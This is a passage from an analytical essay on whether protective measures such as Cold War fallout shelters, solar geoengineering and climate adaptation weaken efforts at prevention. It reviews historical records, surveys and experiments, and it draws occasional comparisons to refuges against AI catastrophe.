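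A president who cared only about American deaths, and who would accept a 1 per cent chance of this war without shelters, could accept 1.9 per cent with fallout shelters and 6.4 per cent with both kinds. The expected number of American deaths would stay the same, as in the earlier worked model. American shelters would not protect Russians or Europeans, so their expected deaths would rise by factors of 1.9 and 6.4.

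Leaders may also believe that no cause justifies a war if deaths would exceed some limit. Kahn asked Americans how many American deaths they would accept to honour the country's commitments in Europe. After some discussion, most named a figure between 10 and 60 million, usually towards the upper end. Nobody he considered serious thought any American action could be justified if it led to the death of more than half the population. The United States had about 183 million people in 1961, so *Time*'s estimates put the loss at 87 per cent without shelters and 46 per cent with fallout shelters. By this standard, fallout shelters alone could bring the losses from a war below the limit. But Kahn's evidence comes from conversations, and people may answer very differently when they have to give the order themselves.

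Some leaders also had better protection than their citizens. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes 1993) describes how the state in the 1950s planned to use taxes to protect the officials it considered essential, while ordinary families were responsible for their own survival. Operation Alert, an annual rehearsal for nuclear war, made the difference visible. In the 1955 exercise, 15,000 federal employees, including the president and his cabinet, moved to 31 undisclosed sites while an imaginary attack killed 8.2 million people. By the reasoning of the previous section, protecting leaders better than citizens is the dangerous kind of protection.

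Oakes found no sign that the exercise reassured anyone in the cabinet. Eisenhower told his colleagues afterwards that the country could not be run in the ordinary way in such conditions and that the exercise had been too optimistic, since it assumed a single strike. In his diary the following January, he considered a study of how a war that July might go. The results were almost as bad with a month's warning as with none. He concluded that the size of the Soviet stockpile limited the damage far more than any American defences did, and that only striking first would reduce the losses much. He rejected a first strike as contrary to American traditions and politically impossible.

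Eisenhower even thought that the Soviet generals should run such an exercise, because it would make them see the danger. Planning for survival had made the danger more vivid to him, an example of risk salience. Oakes's evidence covers only one administration, whose members had studied the matter closely and did not believe the protection would work, so it cannot show how they would have behaved if they had believed in it.

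Kennedy's secret recordings from the Cuban missile crisis contain evidence closer to what the critics feared. On 23 October 1962 he asked his head of civil defence, Steuart Pittman, whether people could leave the cities within reach of the missiles before an American invasion of Cuba. Pittman answered that the existing protection against fallout was in the cities and that the countryside had little or none. At least briefly, the president was considering how to protect civilians as a step towards attacking. He had many other reasons for not invading, so nobody can say whether a more reassuring answer from Pittman would have changed his decision.

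Shelters might also affect leaders through voters. Arthur Waskow (1961), in *Civil defense*, a pamphlet for a Quaker peace organisation, quoted supporters who said that civil defence would "stiffen the national will". He took this to mean that the public would push the government towards the brink of war in a crisis like the one over Berlin. Even shelters that did not work could have this effect, because widespread belief in them could force a future administration into a more belligerent position. This is the false reassurance of the earlier model, except that the voters are mistaken and the president may know better. The effect was never tested, because no American government built the system that *Time* described.

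### How a rival might read them

The objection to fallout shelters is that they weaken nuclear deterrence, even though they cannot be used to attack anyone. Each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy its cities in return, so anything that makes a country's cities safer weakens its rival's power to retaliate.

Suppose that two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and that a surprise attack could destroy 900 of the other side's. If the victim fired back its remaining 100, they might kill 40 million people in the attacking country without shelters, or 5 million if the attacker had first moved its population into good shelters. Against all 1,000 missiles, the same shelters would cut deaths by a much smaller proportion, from 150 million to perhaps 100 million. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds more generally, because shelters can protect people better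 against a weakened attack than against an overwhelming one. A country therefore gets the most from its shelters if it strikes first.

In a crisis, if a rival fears that the shelter builder might find an attack tolerable, it has a reason to fire before its own missiles are destroyed, even if it doesn't believe the builder plans to attack. Knowing this, the builder has a reason to fire even earlier.

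Waskow described an argument over this within the American military. "Counter-force" strategists, mostly in the Air Force, believed the two sides could fight a limited war against each other's bases. They calculated that perhaps 30 million Americans would die in the first stage, and that fallout shelters could protect most of the others. Some also wanted blast shelters and plans for evacuating the cities, so that the United States could threaten to strike first if, for example, Soviet troops took West Berlin. Their opponents, many of them in the Army and Navy, thought no one could control such a war. They preferred a stable deterrent, in which neither side could destroy the other's weapons or protect its own people. Waskow agreed with them and concluded that neither country should have any civil defence.

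The first-strike argument depends largely on how well the rival can hide its weapons. If 900 missiles on submarines would survive any attack, shelters do little for the attacker, who has less to gain from striking first. The type of protection also matters, because fallout shelters leave cities exposed and the rival can still threaten them. Evacuation is riskier than shelters because it happens during the crisis. A rival that saw the roads out of every large city fill with cars would have to decide quickly whether an attack was coming.

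A country whose threat has weakened can also respond more slowly, by building more missiles. In 1959 T. E. Phipps, an analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that a "defense race" could unsettle deterrence as much as an arms race. By the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, had come to believe that the Soviet Union could cancel out new American protection more cheaply than the United States could add it. If that is right, an ambitious programme ends with more weapons on both sides and about as many people at risk as before.

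The limited evidence on how rivals interpret such preparations comes mainly from American reactions to Soviet civil defence. The Soviet Union took civil defence more seriously than the United States did, and in the 1970s Americans disagreed about what this meant. The historian Richard Pipes, who had led an outside review of the CIA's estimates, argued in 1977 that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, citing their defensive preparations as part of the evidence.

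The CIA's own 1978 assessment, *Soviet Civil Defense*, estimated that the programme had more than 100,000 full-time staff and blast shelters for at least 10 to 20 per cent of the urban population. It projected well over 100 million Soviet casualties if the country had only a few hours to prepare, and possibly as few as the low tens of millions if it had a week or more to evacuate the cities. The CIA did not believe that these defences would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk nuclear attack, because the leaders could not be confident that the defences would work.

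Pipes and the CIA drew different conclusions from much the same shelters, which suggests that observers interpret a country's preparations partly through what they already believe about that country. But the Soviet programme did affect American policy. In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter issued a directive that treated civil defence as part of the strategic balance, partly so that the Soviet Union could not use its advantage to coerce the United States in a crisis. This was the race that Phipps had predicted, though it was slow, as Congress continued to spend only around $100 million a year on civil defence. It would be hard to show that Soviet shelters led the United States to build more warheads, since its arsenal was already growing for other reasons.

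### Making nuclear war acceptable at home

Oakes thinks American civil defence was aimed mainly at the American public. On his account, a threat to use nuclear weapons needs the support of the people who would suffer if it failed, and they would withdraw that support if they thought failure meant the end of their country. The government therefore had to persuade them that they could survive a war and return to ordinary life after some rebuilding, and officials chose civil defence to do this.

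Project East River, a government study completed in 1952, divided a nuclear attack into phases and the phases into tasks, until each task seemed manageable. That year three convoys of trucks carried an exhibition called Alert America to about seventy cities, where 1.1 million people saw models of an atomic attack and advice on how to "beat the bomb". For Operation Alert in 1955, the White House set up a press centre in Richmond, Virginia, and kept reporters away from the sites where officials were working. Television executives suggested showing the president at his emergency headquarters, which they thought would be "most reassuring to the American people".

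He also argues in his article that civil defence could work only if society survived more or less intact, in which case it was hardly necessary. The official advice assumed that water would still run from the taps, which required workers to travel over open roads to undamaged plants. His argument is too simple, because fallout can threaten a town that has lost no buildings, and people there would benefit from two weeks underground. It is a better criticism of the promise that life would go back to normal.

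The archives show what officials wanted people to believe, but surveys are needed to find out whether people believed it. Levine and Modell's survey is the most useful. In early 1963, a few months after the Cuban crisis, interviewers questioned 1,382 householders in nine places within 150 miles of Manhattan, from a town beside a bomber base to central Harlem. They also interviewed shelter builders, builders' neighbours and community leaders, for a total of 1,828 interviews.

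Some of the results support Oakes. Only 35 per cent thought that people in their neighbourhood would have an even chance or better of surviving an attack, but 71 per cent thought so if the people were in shelters. The same proportion, 71 per cent, believed that the United States could successfully defend itself against nuclear missiles, although no such defence existed. (Most of them put their faith in deterrence or in existing weapons, so shelters were probably not the source of this confidence.)

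Other results fit badly with the idea that civil defence had lulled the public. People who worried more about war were more likely to favour shelters, and support rose during the interview, after people had answered questions about nuclear war. Those who knew most about nuclear matters were the least likely to approve of the programme, and a quarter of the sample had seen or read nothing about shelters. Only three people mentioned civil defence when asked to name the country's problems. Levine and Modell describe the attitude as passive acceptance, with few active supporters and many critics. A campaign to make nuclear war acceptable would need to engage people more than this.

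Whether supporters of shelters also wanted to limit arms matters more for prevention, but the survey has only indirect evidence on this, from people who had built shelters. Builders tended to see armed force as a legitimate instrument of policy, while other people more often saw it as an evil to be removed from international affairs. Builders did not favour a preventive attack, but they did not want the country to promise never to make one. They supported a strong world organisation that could guarantee limits on the use of force as much as anyone else did, but were less keen on moving money from arms to medical research.

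The builders were also wealthier and better educated than most of their neighbours, and far more likely to own a detached house with room for a shelter. They may well have held these views before they built one. *Divergent Reactions to the Threat of War*, published in *Science* in 1963 by Paul Ekman and colleagues, has the same problem. It compared people who had turned to shelters with people who had joined peace groups. Both groups had already chosen what to do, so differences in their beliefs may explain the choice instead of resulting from it. The comparison also leaves out the great majority of Americans, who did neither. To learn whether a shelter changes its owner's views, researchers would have needed to interview the same people before and after they built one.

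Neighbours provide a slightly better test, since they saw a shelter go up without having chosen to build it. Most were indifferent, and the builder's reputation did not suffer. Some less well-off neighbours tended to deny that shelters were desirable while conceding that they were useful, which Levine and Modell attributed to resentment at being outspent. The interviewers did not check whether the neighbours' support for arms control changed.

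### Defeatism and protest

Dana Farnsworth, the director of Harvard's health services, said in the radio debate with Kistiakowsky in February 1962 that the emphasis on shelters was "making defeatists out of us". He also complained that relying on them drew attention away from working for peace and maintaining the forces that deterred an attack. If Americans had to be defeated, he wanted them to face it with courage "and even gaiety" rather than by crawling into the ground.

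Farnsworth offered no evidence, and the nine-town survey gives his charge little support among people interested in shelters. Eight in ten people without a shelter had never seriously thought of building one, and they were less likely than those who had to believe that they could personally do anything about the threat of war. Among those who had considered it, the people who still intended to build were much gloomier about the chances of war than those who had changed their minds. That gloom may have been the reason for their plans, and people who expect war but still save up for a shelter are pessimistic rather than fatalistic.

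Other people's reactions are harder to judge. Parents of young children worried more about war than people without children did, yet they were less likely to favour shelters. Levine and Modell suspected that thoughts of annihilation weighed most on people with families to protect. One reader told the *Christian Science Monitor* that investing in shelters meant admitting that nuclear weapons did not deter. Critics of a refuge for AI catastrophes fear the same inference. But the reader, like many others who disliked the programme, did not conclude that nothing could be done.

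The complaint about attention and money has a better basis in principle. Linus Pauling, the chemist and campaigner against nuclear tests, thought that money spent on making war less likely would save more American lives than the same amount spent on civil defence. But civil defence received only about $250 million in its best year, compared with a military budget of around $50 billion, and Congress might not have spent the money on disarmament if it had not spent it on shelters.

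Visible preparation also gave opponents something to protest. New York required everyone to take cover during Operation Alert, and pacifists had been arrested for refusing since 1955. In 1959 two mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, joined the protest, arguing that the drills endangered their children. They formed a committee and recruited other parents at playgrounds and schools. According to Robey, almost 2,000 people refused to take cover in the city in 1960, many of them with children and playpens, which made the police reluctant to arrest them. Women Strike for Peace, a national campaign against nuclear testing and the arms race that began in November 1961, used similar tactics.

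The timing makes these episodes hard to interpret. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, found that concern about war rose during the Berlin crisis, at the same time as the shelter boom. The crisis may have led some people to buy shelter supplies and others to protest, without either activity affecting the other. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. Shelters did not prevent the treaty, but after Berlin and Cuba the American and Soviet governments had strong reasons to sign it whatever the public thought of shelters.

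The dispute resumed around 1980, this time over evacuation. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion programme, mainly to evacuate likely target areas before an attack. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official who had previously studied Soviet civil defence at Boeing, told a reporter that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth: "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." The remark made the plan look ridiculous, and critics quoted it for years as proof that the government thought it could win a nuclear war.

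Many local governments refused to take part in the planning. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already sent its residents a booklet saying that the only protection against nuclear war was to prevent it. Congress provided much less money than Reagan had asked for, and the government abandoned the evacuation scheme within a few years. Meanwhile the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons grew quickly. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May.

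The evacuation plan was one of several grievances for protesters, who also feared new missiles in Europe and officials' loose talk about fighting a nuclear war. But it is hard to find evidence that the plan reassured the public in the way critics of civil defence had predicted since the 1950s. Many of those who noticed the plan wanted fewer weapons.

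## Experiments on solar geoengineering and support for emissions cuts

Researchers can randomly assign information about solar geoengineering, whereas nobody assigned fallout shelters at random. Most people know little about the technology, so an experimenter can explain it to half of a sample and check whether that half's support for cutting emissions differs from the other half's.

The best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would put tiny particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight into space. It would be quick and fairly cheap, but carbon dioxide would keep accumulating and making the oceans more acidic. The particles might also damage the ozone layer or change rainfall, and temperatures would jump if a government suddenly stopped the injections.

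Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering. The legal scholar Jesse Reynolds says the most common reason people oppose it is the fear that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. This concern became practical in 2021, when the US National Academies recommended a five-year research programme costing $100–200 million. If merely discussing the technology makes people less willing to cut emissions, even research could do harm.

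### Two predictions and how to test them

People who learn about solar geoengineering and believe it would work will do less to cut emissions if risk compensation dominates. If risk salience dominates, they will support stronger action, because hearing that scientists are considering dimming the sun will convince them that climate change is worse than they had realised.

People might also do more to cut emissions because they dislike solar geoengineering and hope to make it unnecessary. This motive doesn't depend on how dangerous they think climate change is. The distinction matters for refuges because a refuge might make a danger more vivid, but few people would work harder on prevention just to avoid needing a shelter for a hundred people.

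If support falls below the control group's level, that is evidence of risk compensation. If it rises, either of the other two responses could explain it. But any text about geoengineering also reminds readers of climate change, which may by itself change their answers. Careful experiments therefore include a salience control, a group that reads about climate change but not geoengineering.

### Buying carbon offsets

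Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz ran an early German experiment that measured behaviour, reported in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2015; journal version 2016). They recruited people from an online panel and gave each €10. Everyone read a short text about climate change. One group also read about the risks and benefits of aerosol injection, and another read an equally long text about future warming. Participants could then keep the money or spend some of it on carbon offsets, which cost €1 each and paid for a cut of 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

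On average, people bought 4.0 offsets after the short text, 4.2 after the longer one and 4.6 after reading about aerosol injection. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers adjusted for age, education and several attitudes, such as how strongly people felt a moral duty to help and how effective they thought offsets were. After the adjustment, reading about aerosol injection raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets, or roughly 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If the text had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about one in ninety experiments.

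A weakness of the adjustment is that participants answered the attitude questions after reading the text, and some answered them after spending the money. If the text changed those answers, adjusting for them can create a difference or hide one. The final sample also included only 658 of the 1,262 people who finished the survey. Most of the others had gone through it too quickly to have read the material or had answered "don't know" to an important question. The study is therefore good evidence against a large fall in purchases, but weaker evidence for a rise.

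Merk and colleagues also tried to explain the rise. In the group that read about aerosol injection, 42 per cent said it made them more alarmed about climate change and 3 per cent said it made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so increased alarm does not seem to explain the result. The researchers think that people saw the technology as a threat and wanted to make its use less likely. People who rejected even laboratory research bought somewhat more offsets, which fits this explanation, but people with no objection to the research also bought more. People who thought the technology would work, and so had the most reason to relax, bought about as many offsets as the control groups.

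### A hypothetical vote on a carbon tax

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a national tax of $15 per ton of carbon dioxide, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Half of them first read a summary of solar geoengineering. Support was 68.7 per cent among those who read it and 65.5 per cent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 3.5 points and became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people thought the tax would work. As in the German study, people gave some of those answers after reading the summary, which may have influenced them. The survey also had no salience control, so the extra reading may have had an effect whatever its subject.

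Stated-preference studies ask people what they would do without making them do it, so a hypothetical vote costs the voter nothing. The researchers took their proposal from a measure that Washington state put to its voters in 2018, and only about 43 per cent voted for it. Those voters had heard a long campaign against the measure and expected to pay. Comparing two groups can still be informative if both exaggerate their support equally, but nobody can check whether they do. Participants who realise that a study is about climate policy may also give the answers they think the researchers want.

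### An experiment that hid its purpose

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tried to deal with all of these problems. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. They told 2,284 Americans that the study was about current topics, and everyone read texts about abortion and gene editing. One group also read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third about racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions on the texts, and could then keep the money or give it to a climate charity or another charity. They could also click on a link to a climate petition.

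Participants also answered questions about support for a carbon tax and plans to cut emissions, under a payment scheme meant to encourage honesty. They guessed how others would respond, and could win a small bonus if their own answers were more common than people had predicted. In theory, an honest answer gives the best chance of winning because people tend to underestimate how many others share their views.

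The table compares the unadjusted averages from all three studies. In the German study, even the control group read a short text about climate change.

| Study and outcome | Control group | Group with more text on climate change | Group with text on geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues: offsets bought, out of 10 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Cherry and colleagues, 2021: would vote for a carbon tax | 65.5% | – | 68.7% |
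| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo: gave to a climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Same study: clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Same study: support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Same study: intention to cut own emissions, from 1 to 5 | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the outcomes in the 2024 experiment differed significantly between the geoengineering group and the control group that read about racism. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out. They concluded that reading about geoengineering changed the share of people donating by less than 5 percentage points and the share clicking on the petition by less than 6, and they doubted that effects this small would matter for policy. But only about 15 per cent of people donated, so a fall of 5 points would mean losing about a third of the donors.

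In one comparison, however, people who had read about geoengineering were less inclined to cut their own emissions than people who had read about ordinary ways of cutting them. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo do not count this as moral hazard, because the geoengineering group was no less willing than people who had read nothing about climate change. Willingness to cut one's own emissions was also only one of five outcomes in an analysis they had not planned. Still, the result suggests that a message about a backup plan could do harm without reassuring anyone, by taking the place of a message about prevention.

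The newest survey experiment, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result with a different design. Some of its 2,509 US participants read balanced information about geoengineering, either alone or with a message about the need to stop burning fossil fuels. The information had no detectable effect on average support for cutting emissions, though it may have raised support among people who were less supportive at the start. Readers also became more convinced that climate change is a daunting problem that cannot be solved without cutting emissions. They found the problem more daunting without becoming detectably less supportive of cuts on average, which is slight evidence against the fear that a backup plan makes people fatalistic.

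### Framing and messengers

These studies described geoengineering neutrally, and a less careful description might have a different effect. A 2019 experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that Americans who read about geoengineering became less supportive of mitigation. According to Cherry and colleagues, this happened when the text presented geoengineering as a major solution to climate change. An oil company lobbying against a carbon tax would probably present it the same way.

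Research on carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, has also produced conflicting results. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues found that learning about it can reduce support for mitigation policies, perhaps because climate change then seems less threatening. In 2022 the same four researchers, led by Sol Hart, controlled for what people had read about climate change and found no such reduction. The effect therefore seems to depend on the information that accompanies the message. A press release about a refuge might have a different effect if it opened with the danger rather than the shelter, but nobody has compared the two.

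The largest experiment took place on Facebook. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, paid for advertisements on behalf of a large American environmental group and showed them to about 340,000 users. They counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. (Wagner co-directed Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, which helped to fund the work.)

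In the first round, in June 2018, some users saw an advertisement asking whether clean technology could help with climate change, and others saw the same advertisement with solar geoengineering instead. About 1.9 per cent of all users liked the page. Mentioning geoengineering made no significant difference in any audience when the advertisements presented it as part of a "rational" or "sensible" climate policy. It had an effect only among people interested in the environment, and only in an advertisement that accused "Big Oil" of making excuses against climate action. Adding geoengineering as the latest excuse raised likes among conservatives by 0.6 percentage points and lowered them among liberals by 0.7. Merk and Wagner attribute this to the original attack on Big Oil, which pleased liberals and put conservatives off. Adding geoengineering seems to have made the advertisement less partisan.

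The newsletter results fit the article's title less well. In 2019 the researchers compared an ordinary message about cutting emissions with messages that presented geoengineering either as an addition to emissions cuts or as a replacement for them. Among liberals, 2.06 per cent signed up after the ordinary message, but only 0.89 per cent after the "addition" message and 1.25 per cent after the "replacement" one. Sign-ups also fell among moderates, from 1.34 to about 0.9 per cent. Among conservatives the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. In a parallel test that counted likes, the rate among moderates was higher for the "addition" message than for the ordinary one (3.56 against 2.55 per cent).

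The fall in sign-ups is hard to interpret. The "replacement" message asked people to support the group's work on geoengineering, so anyone who refused may have been defending emissions cuts. The "addition" message was longer than the ordinary one and told readers not to let geoengineering distract them, which may have confused people who had never heard of it. Facebook's software also chose which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

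Findings about subgroups also vary from study to study. In the 2021 vote, geoengineering raised support for the tax by about six points among people with egalitarian or communitarian values, who already favoured it strongly, and had no effect on people with hierarchical or individualist values. Antoan and colleagues found signs of a rise in support among people who were initially less supportive. When researchers divide a sample in several ways, some differences will appear by chance, so neither pattern is reliable yet.

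### Games with real money

Surveys treat mitigation as a personal choice. But the benefit of one country's emissions cuts depends on what other countries do, and one country could start geoengineering against the wishes of the rest. Economists study such situations by having small groups play games for real money.

*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 120 students played in groups of three. Each player received 100 units of game money per round and could invest some of it in protecting the whole group from a disaster. In some sessions, after seeing the results of their investments, players could also choose a level of geoengineering for free. The highest level anyone chose applied to all three. Each player had a different preferred level, and too much was as harmful as too little.

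Nobody could use geoengineering in the first five rounds, and players in the two kinds of session invested about the same, 48 units on average. After that, investment averaged 32.6 in sessions without geoengineering and 41.0 in sessions with it. Players who wanted the most geoengineering usually set the level for everyone, and the average level was 25 per cent above the best one for the group. The researchers suspect that the others invested more to limit the harm such a player could do. Some of the gap could also come from the interruption of introducing a new rule, since cooperation in these games often recovers for a while after any interruption.

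*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) reports an experiment in which the technology is dangerous. In the simplest version, four players start with 50 tokens each and face a disaster that will take everything they have unless they protect it. Each player privately decides how many tokens to pay into a group account. Every token in the account protects 1 per cent of whatever each player has kept, so if all four pay 25, everyone is fully protected and keeps the other 25. But each player would then gain by paying less. If players care only about their own winnings, theory predicts that each will pay 10 tokens. This protects 40 per cent of the 40 tokens each has kept, leaving each with 16.

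In some sessions, if the group account fell short of 100 tokens, any single player could deploy a technology for free. If it worked, everybody kept their remaining tokens, and if it failed, they lost them all. Players knew the chance of success before they paid anything, and it varied by round between 10 and 90 per cent.

A player who cares only about average winnings should deploy whenever the chance of success is greater than the percentage already protected. With a 90 per cent chance, members of a group that pays nothing and deploys win 45 tokens each on average, compared with 25 from full cooperation, so this plan is sensible for the group as well as the individual. With a 30 per cent chance, the same plan wins only 15 tokens each on average, so players should ignore the technology and pay their usual 10.

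The 104 participants each played twelve rounds and earned about $20. In some rounds, two players started with more tokens than the others.

| Chance that the technology works | Average paid in, out of 100 needed | Groups that reached full protection | Players who deployed when their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
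| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |

Players contributed much more than the theory predicted, even without the technology. When the technology was risky, they contributed still more, and groups were over four times as likely to reach full protection. This increase came mainly from players who started with more tokens in the unequal rounds and so had more to lose if somebody deployed the technology. When it was 90 per cent likely to work, players contributed less, but that drop could have been due to chance.

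Their fear was reasonable. When the technology had a 50 per cent chance of success, 23 groups fell short of full protection, and about 14 of their 92 members deployed it. Unless these people were concentrated in a few groups, roughly half of the 23 groups had at least one of them, and on average half of those groups would lose everything. The players put more into prevention, but they also faced a danger that did not exist in the ordinary game.

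The most recent of these games varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, found that geoengineering generally increased cooperation, but that mitigation fell significantly as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain. Players who stood to benefit most from the technology tended to cut their contributions, while those it could hurt raised theirs.

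This agrees with the economic model of protection. It also undermines the most comforting reading of the earlier games, because people increased their efforts largely out of fear of what others might do with the technology. A refuge for a hundred people poses no such threat to outsiders, so there is no reason to expect it to cause a similar rise in prevention. A private bunker that its owner trusts is more like the 90 per cent case.

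Talbot Andrews and two colleagues (2022) designed a game without that threat, in which geoengineering could fail but could not make things worse. Players in the role of citizens contributed as much to mitigation as they did when geoengineering was unavailable. Together, the games suggest that people do less to prevent harm when protection is very reliable, and otherwise do about the same or more. However, the players were mostly strangers with about $20 at stake, and they faced no pressure from voters or lobbyists.

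### How much the small effects settle

The experiments make it unlikely that a neutral description of solar geoengineering causes a large, immediate fall in the average American's support for emissions cuts. This result is fairly secure because researchers have found it in different samples, and when measuring support by real donations as well as survey answers.

Small effects are harder to exclude, and how much they matter depends on how much protection a measure offers. Solar geoengineering might prevent a large part of the damage from warming, so it could be worthwhile even if it slightly weakened mitigation. But a rise in risk of about 1 per cent would cancel the benefit of a refuge that removes 1 per cent of society's loss. An experiment that can only rule out losing a third of donors cannot detect a change that small. Nobody knows, either, how a change in donations or survey answers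 would affect the probability of a catastrophe.

Each participant also read only one short text, usually on one occasion. Real debates last for years, and people with an interest in the outcome supply much of the information. If a company kept telling the public that geoengineering made a carbon tax unnecessary, the effect might build up without a short survey revealing it. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo concede that their text may have been too subtle to change anyone's mind because they hid it among others.

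Antoan and colleagues concluded that concerns about moral hazard should not discourage geoengineering research. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, replied on an online mailing list with the more basic objection that public opinion does not determine how one policy affects another. Most Americans already want faster emissions cuts, he pointed out, but their government has not delivered them. He expects elites to decide on geoengineering, and thinks research on it could help them justify weaker mitigation without changing many voters' minds.

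Douglas MacMartin, an engineer who studies geoengineering, agreed that surveys are a poor guide to what governments do. But he doubted that people would see the technology as a reason to stop cutting emissions, just as drivers don't run red lights because they have airbags. He also objected to the moral reasoning behind a research ban, which he thought assumes that rich people will cut their emissions only if they see enough poor people dying.

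There is little evidence on people with more influence. In a 2019 survey by the team behind the German offset study, laypeople's answers showed signs of moral hazard, while those of experts on climate engineering did not. This is encouraging, but researchers who know the risks of a technology may react differently from a finance minister looking for savings. *Navigating Plan C*, published by SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, reports that researchers and policy experts in informal surveys disagreed about whether the technology would slow emissions cuts or speed them up.

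Solar geoengineering might also affect emissions cuts without changing anyone's attitudes. *How may solar geoengineering impact global prospects for climate change mitigation?* describes financial as well as behavioural links between the two. For instance, investors who expected geoengineering to reduce the pressure for strict climate policy might put less money into clean energy, even if they cared about the climate as much as before. An experiment that gives people a text and asks for their opinions would not detect this.

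*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, by Andrews and colleagues, suggests another way officials could matter. Players in the role of citizens did not relax, but those in the role of policymakers expected them to, at least to some extent. Joseph Jebari and colleagues had raised a similar concern, suggesting that talking about moral hazard could itself do harm. If real officials make the same mistake, they may withhold a useful measure or plan for public indifference that never comes.

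## Climate adaptation, carbon removal and delay by governments

For about fifteen years, many climate campaigners avoided discussing adaptation, though it was useful, because they expected it to weaken prevention. Policymakers in the 1980s had treated adaptation as one of society's main options. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, attacked it as a kind of laziness and "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time to save our skins". Critics of this attitude compared it to the religious right's dislike of sex education, which rests on the fear that teaching people about safer sex encourages them to have sex.

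Gore worried about false reassurance. Others objected to adaptation because they thought it meant giving up on cutting emissions, so "nobody talked about it", Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, recalled in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation*.

### How the taboo ended

By 2007 adaptation was returning to official reports. In *Climate change 2007*, a *Nature* commentary subtitled "Lifting the taboo on adaptation", Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) argued that the silence about it could not last. They gave three reasons, which Forest Policy Pub (2019), a forestry blog, reprinted. First, emissions cuts take decades to affect the climate, so some warming was already unavoidable. Second, people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as building on coasts. Scientists had known for decades that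 a disaster like Hurricane Katrina would eventually strike New Orleans, whatever happened to the climate. Third, developing countries were demanding help, as they had in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

These are good reasons to adapt, but they do not show that the campaigners were wrong about how people behave, because adaptation could have been necessary and still have weakened mitigation. The argument about unavoidable warming also applies poorly to AI, because nobody has shown that past decisions have already made a loss of control inevitable.

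Gore publicly changed his mind a year later. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes him telling *The Economist*, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention." He said he changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. He did not cite evidence that adaptation left prevention unharmed, and hardly any existed, since researchers ran most of the relevant experiments after 2010.

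### What people think after reading about adaptation

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, showed participants one of three versions of a news article, which presented an irrigation technology as a way to use water efficiently, to cut emissions or to protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the other two, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A further experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment provided evidence that discussing adaptation lowers support for mitigation. However, willingness to subsidise an irrigation technology is a poor measure of support for cutting emissions, particularly among participants who have just read that it protects against drought.

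In a British experiment in 2014, 800 participants read about the threats that climate change poses to the UK, and then about how either individuals or the government could either cut emissions or adapt. On average, the adaptation and mitigation texts produced the same belief in climate change, willingness to act and support for mitigation policies. Participants who were less worried at the start responded better to the adaptation text, while those who were more worried responded better to the mitigation text. The researchers suspected that unconcerned people resist messages that seem to lead to regulation. They cautioned that these differences were small compared with the effect of people's existing concern.

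Every group in the British experiment read about at least one of the two policies. If both texts had lowered support for emissions cuts by the same amount, the experiment would not have detected it.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, asked 2,000 Americans whether they would support a higher tax on petrol. Everyone read a short article about the tax (the researchers described the materials in The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs of dealing with climate*). The control group read that failing to slow climate change could bring an "environmental catastrophe". The others read about the costs of living with a warmer climate, such as higher electricity bills, and one version put the extra cost at $500 a year. Support for the tax was slightly higher among people who read about these costs, and the specific figure had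 a larger effect than a general warning.

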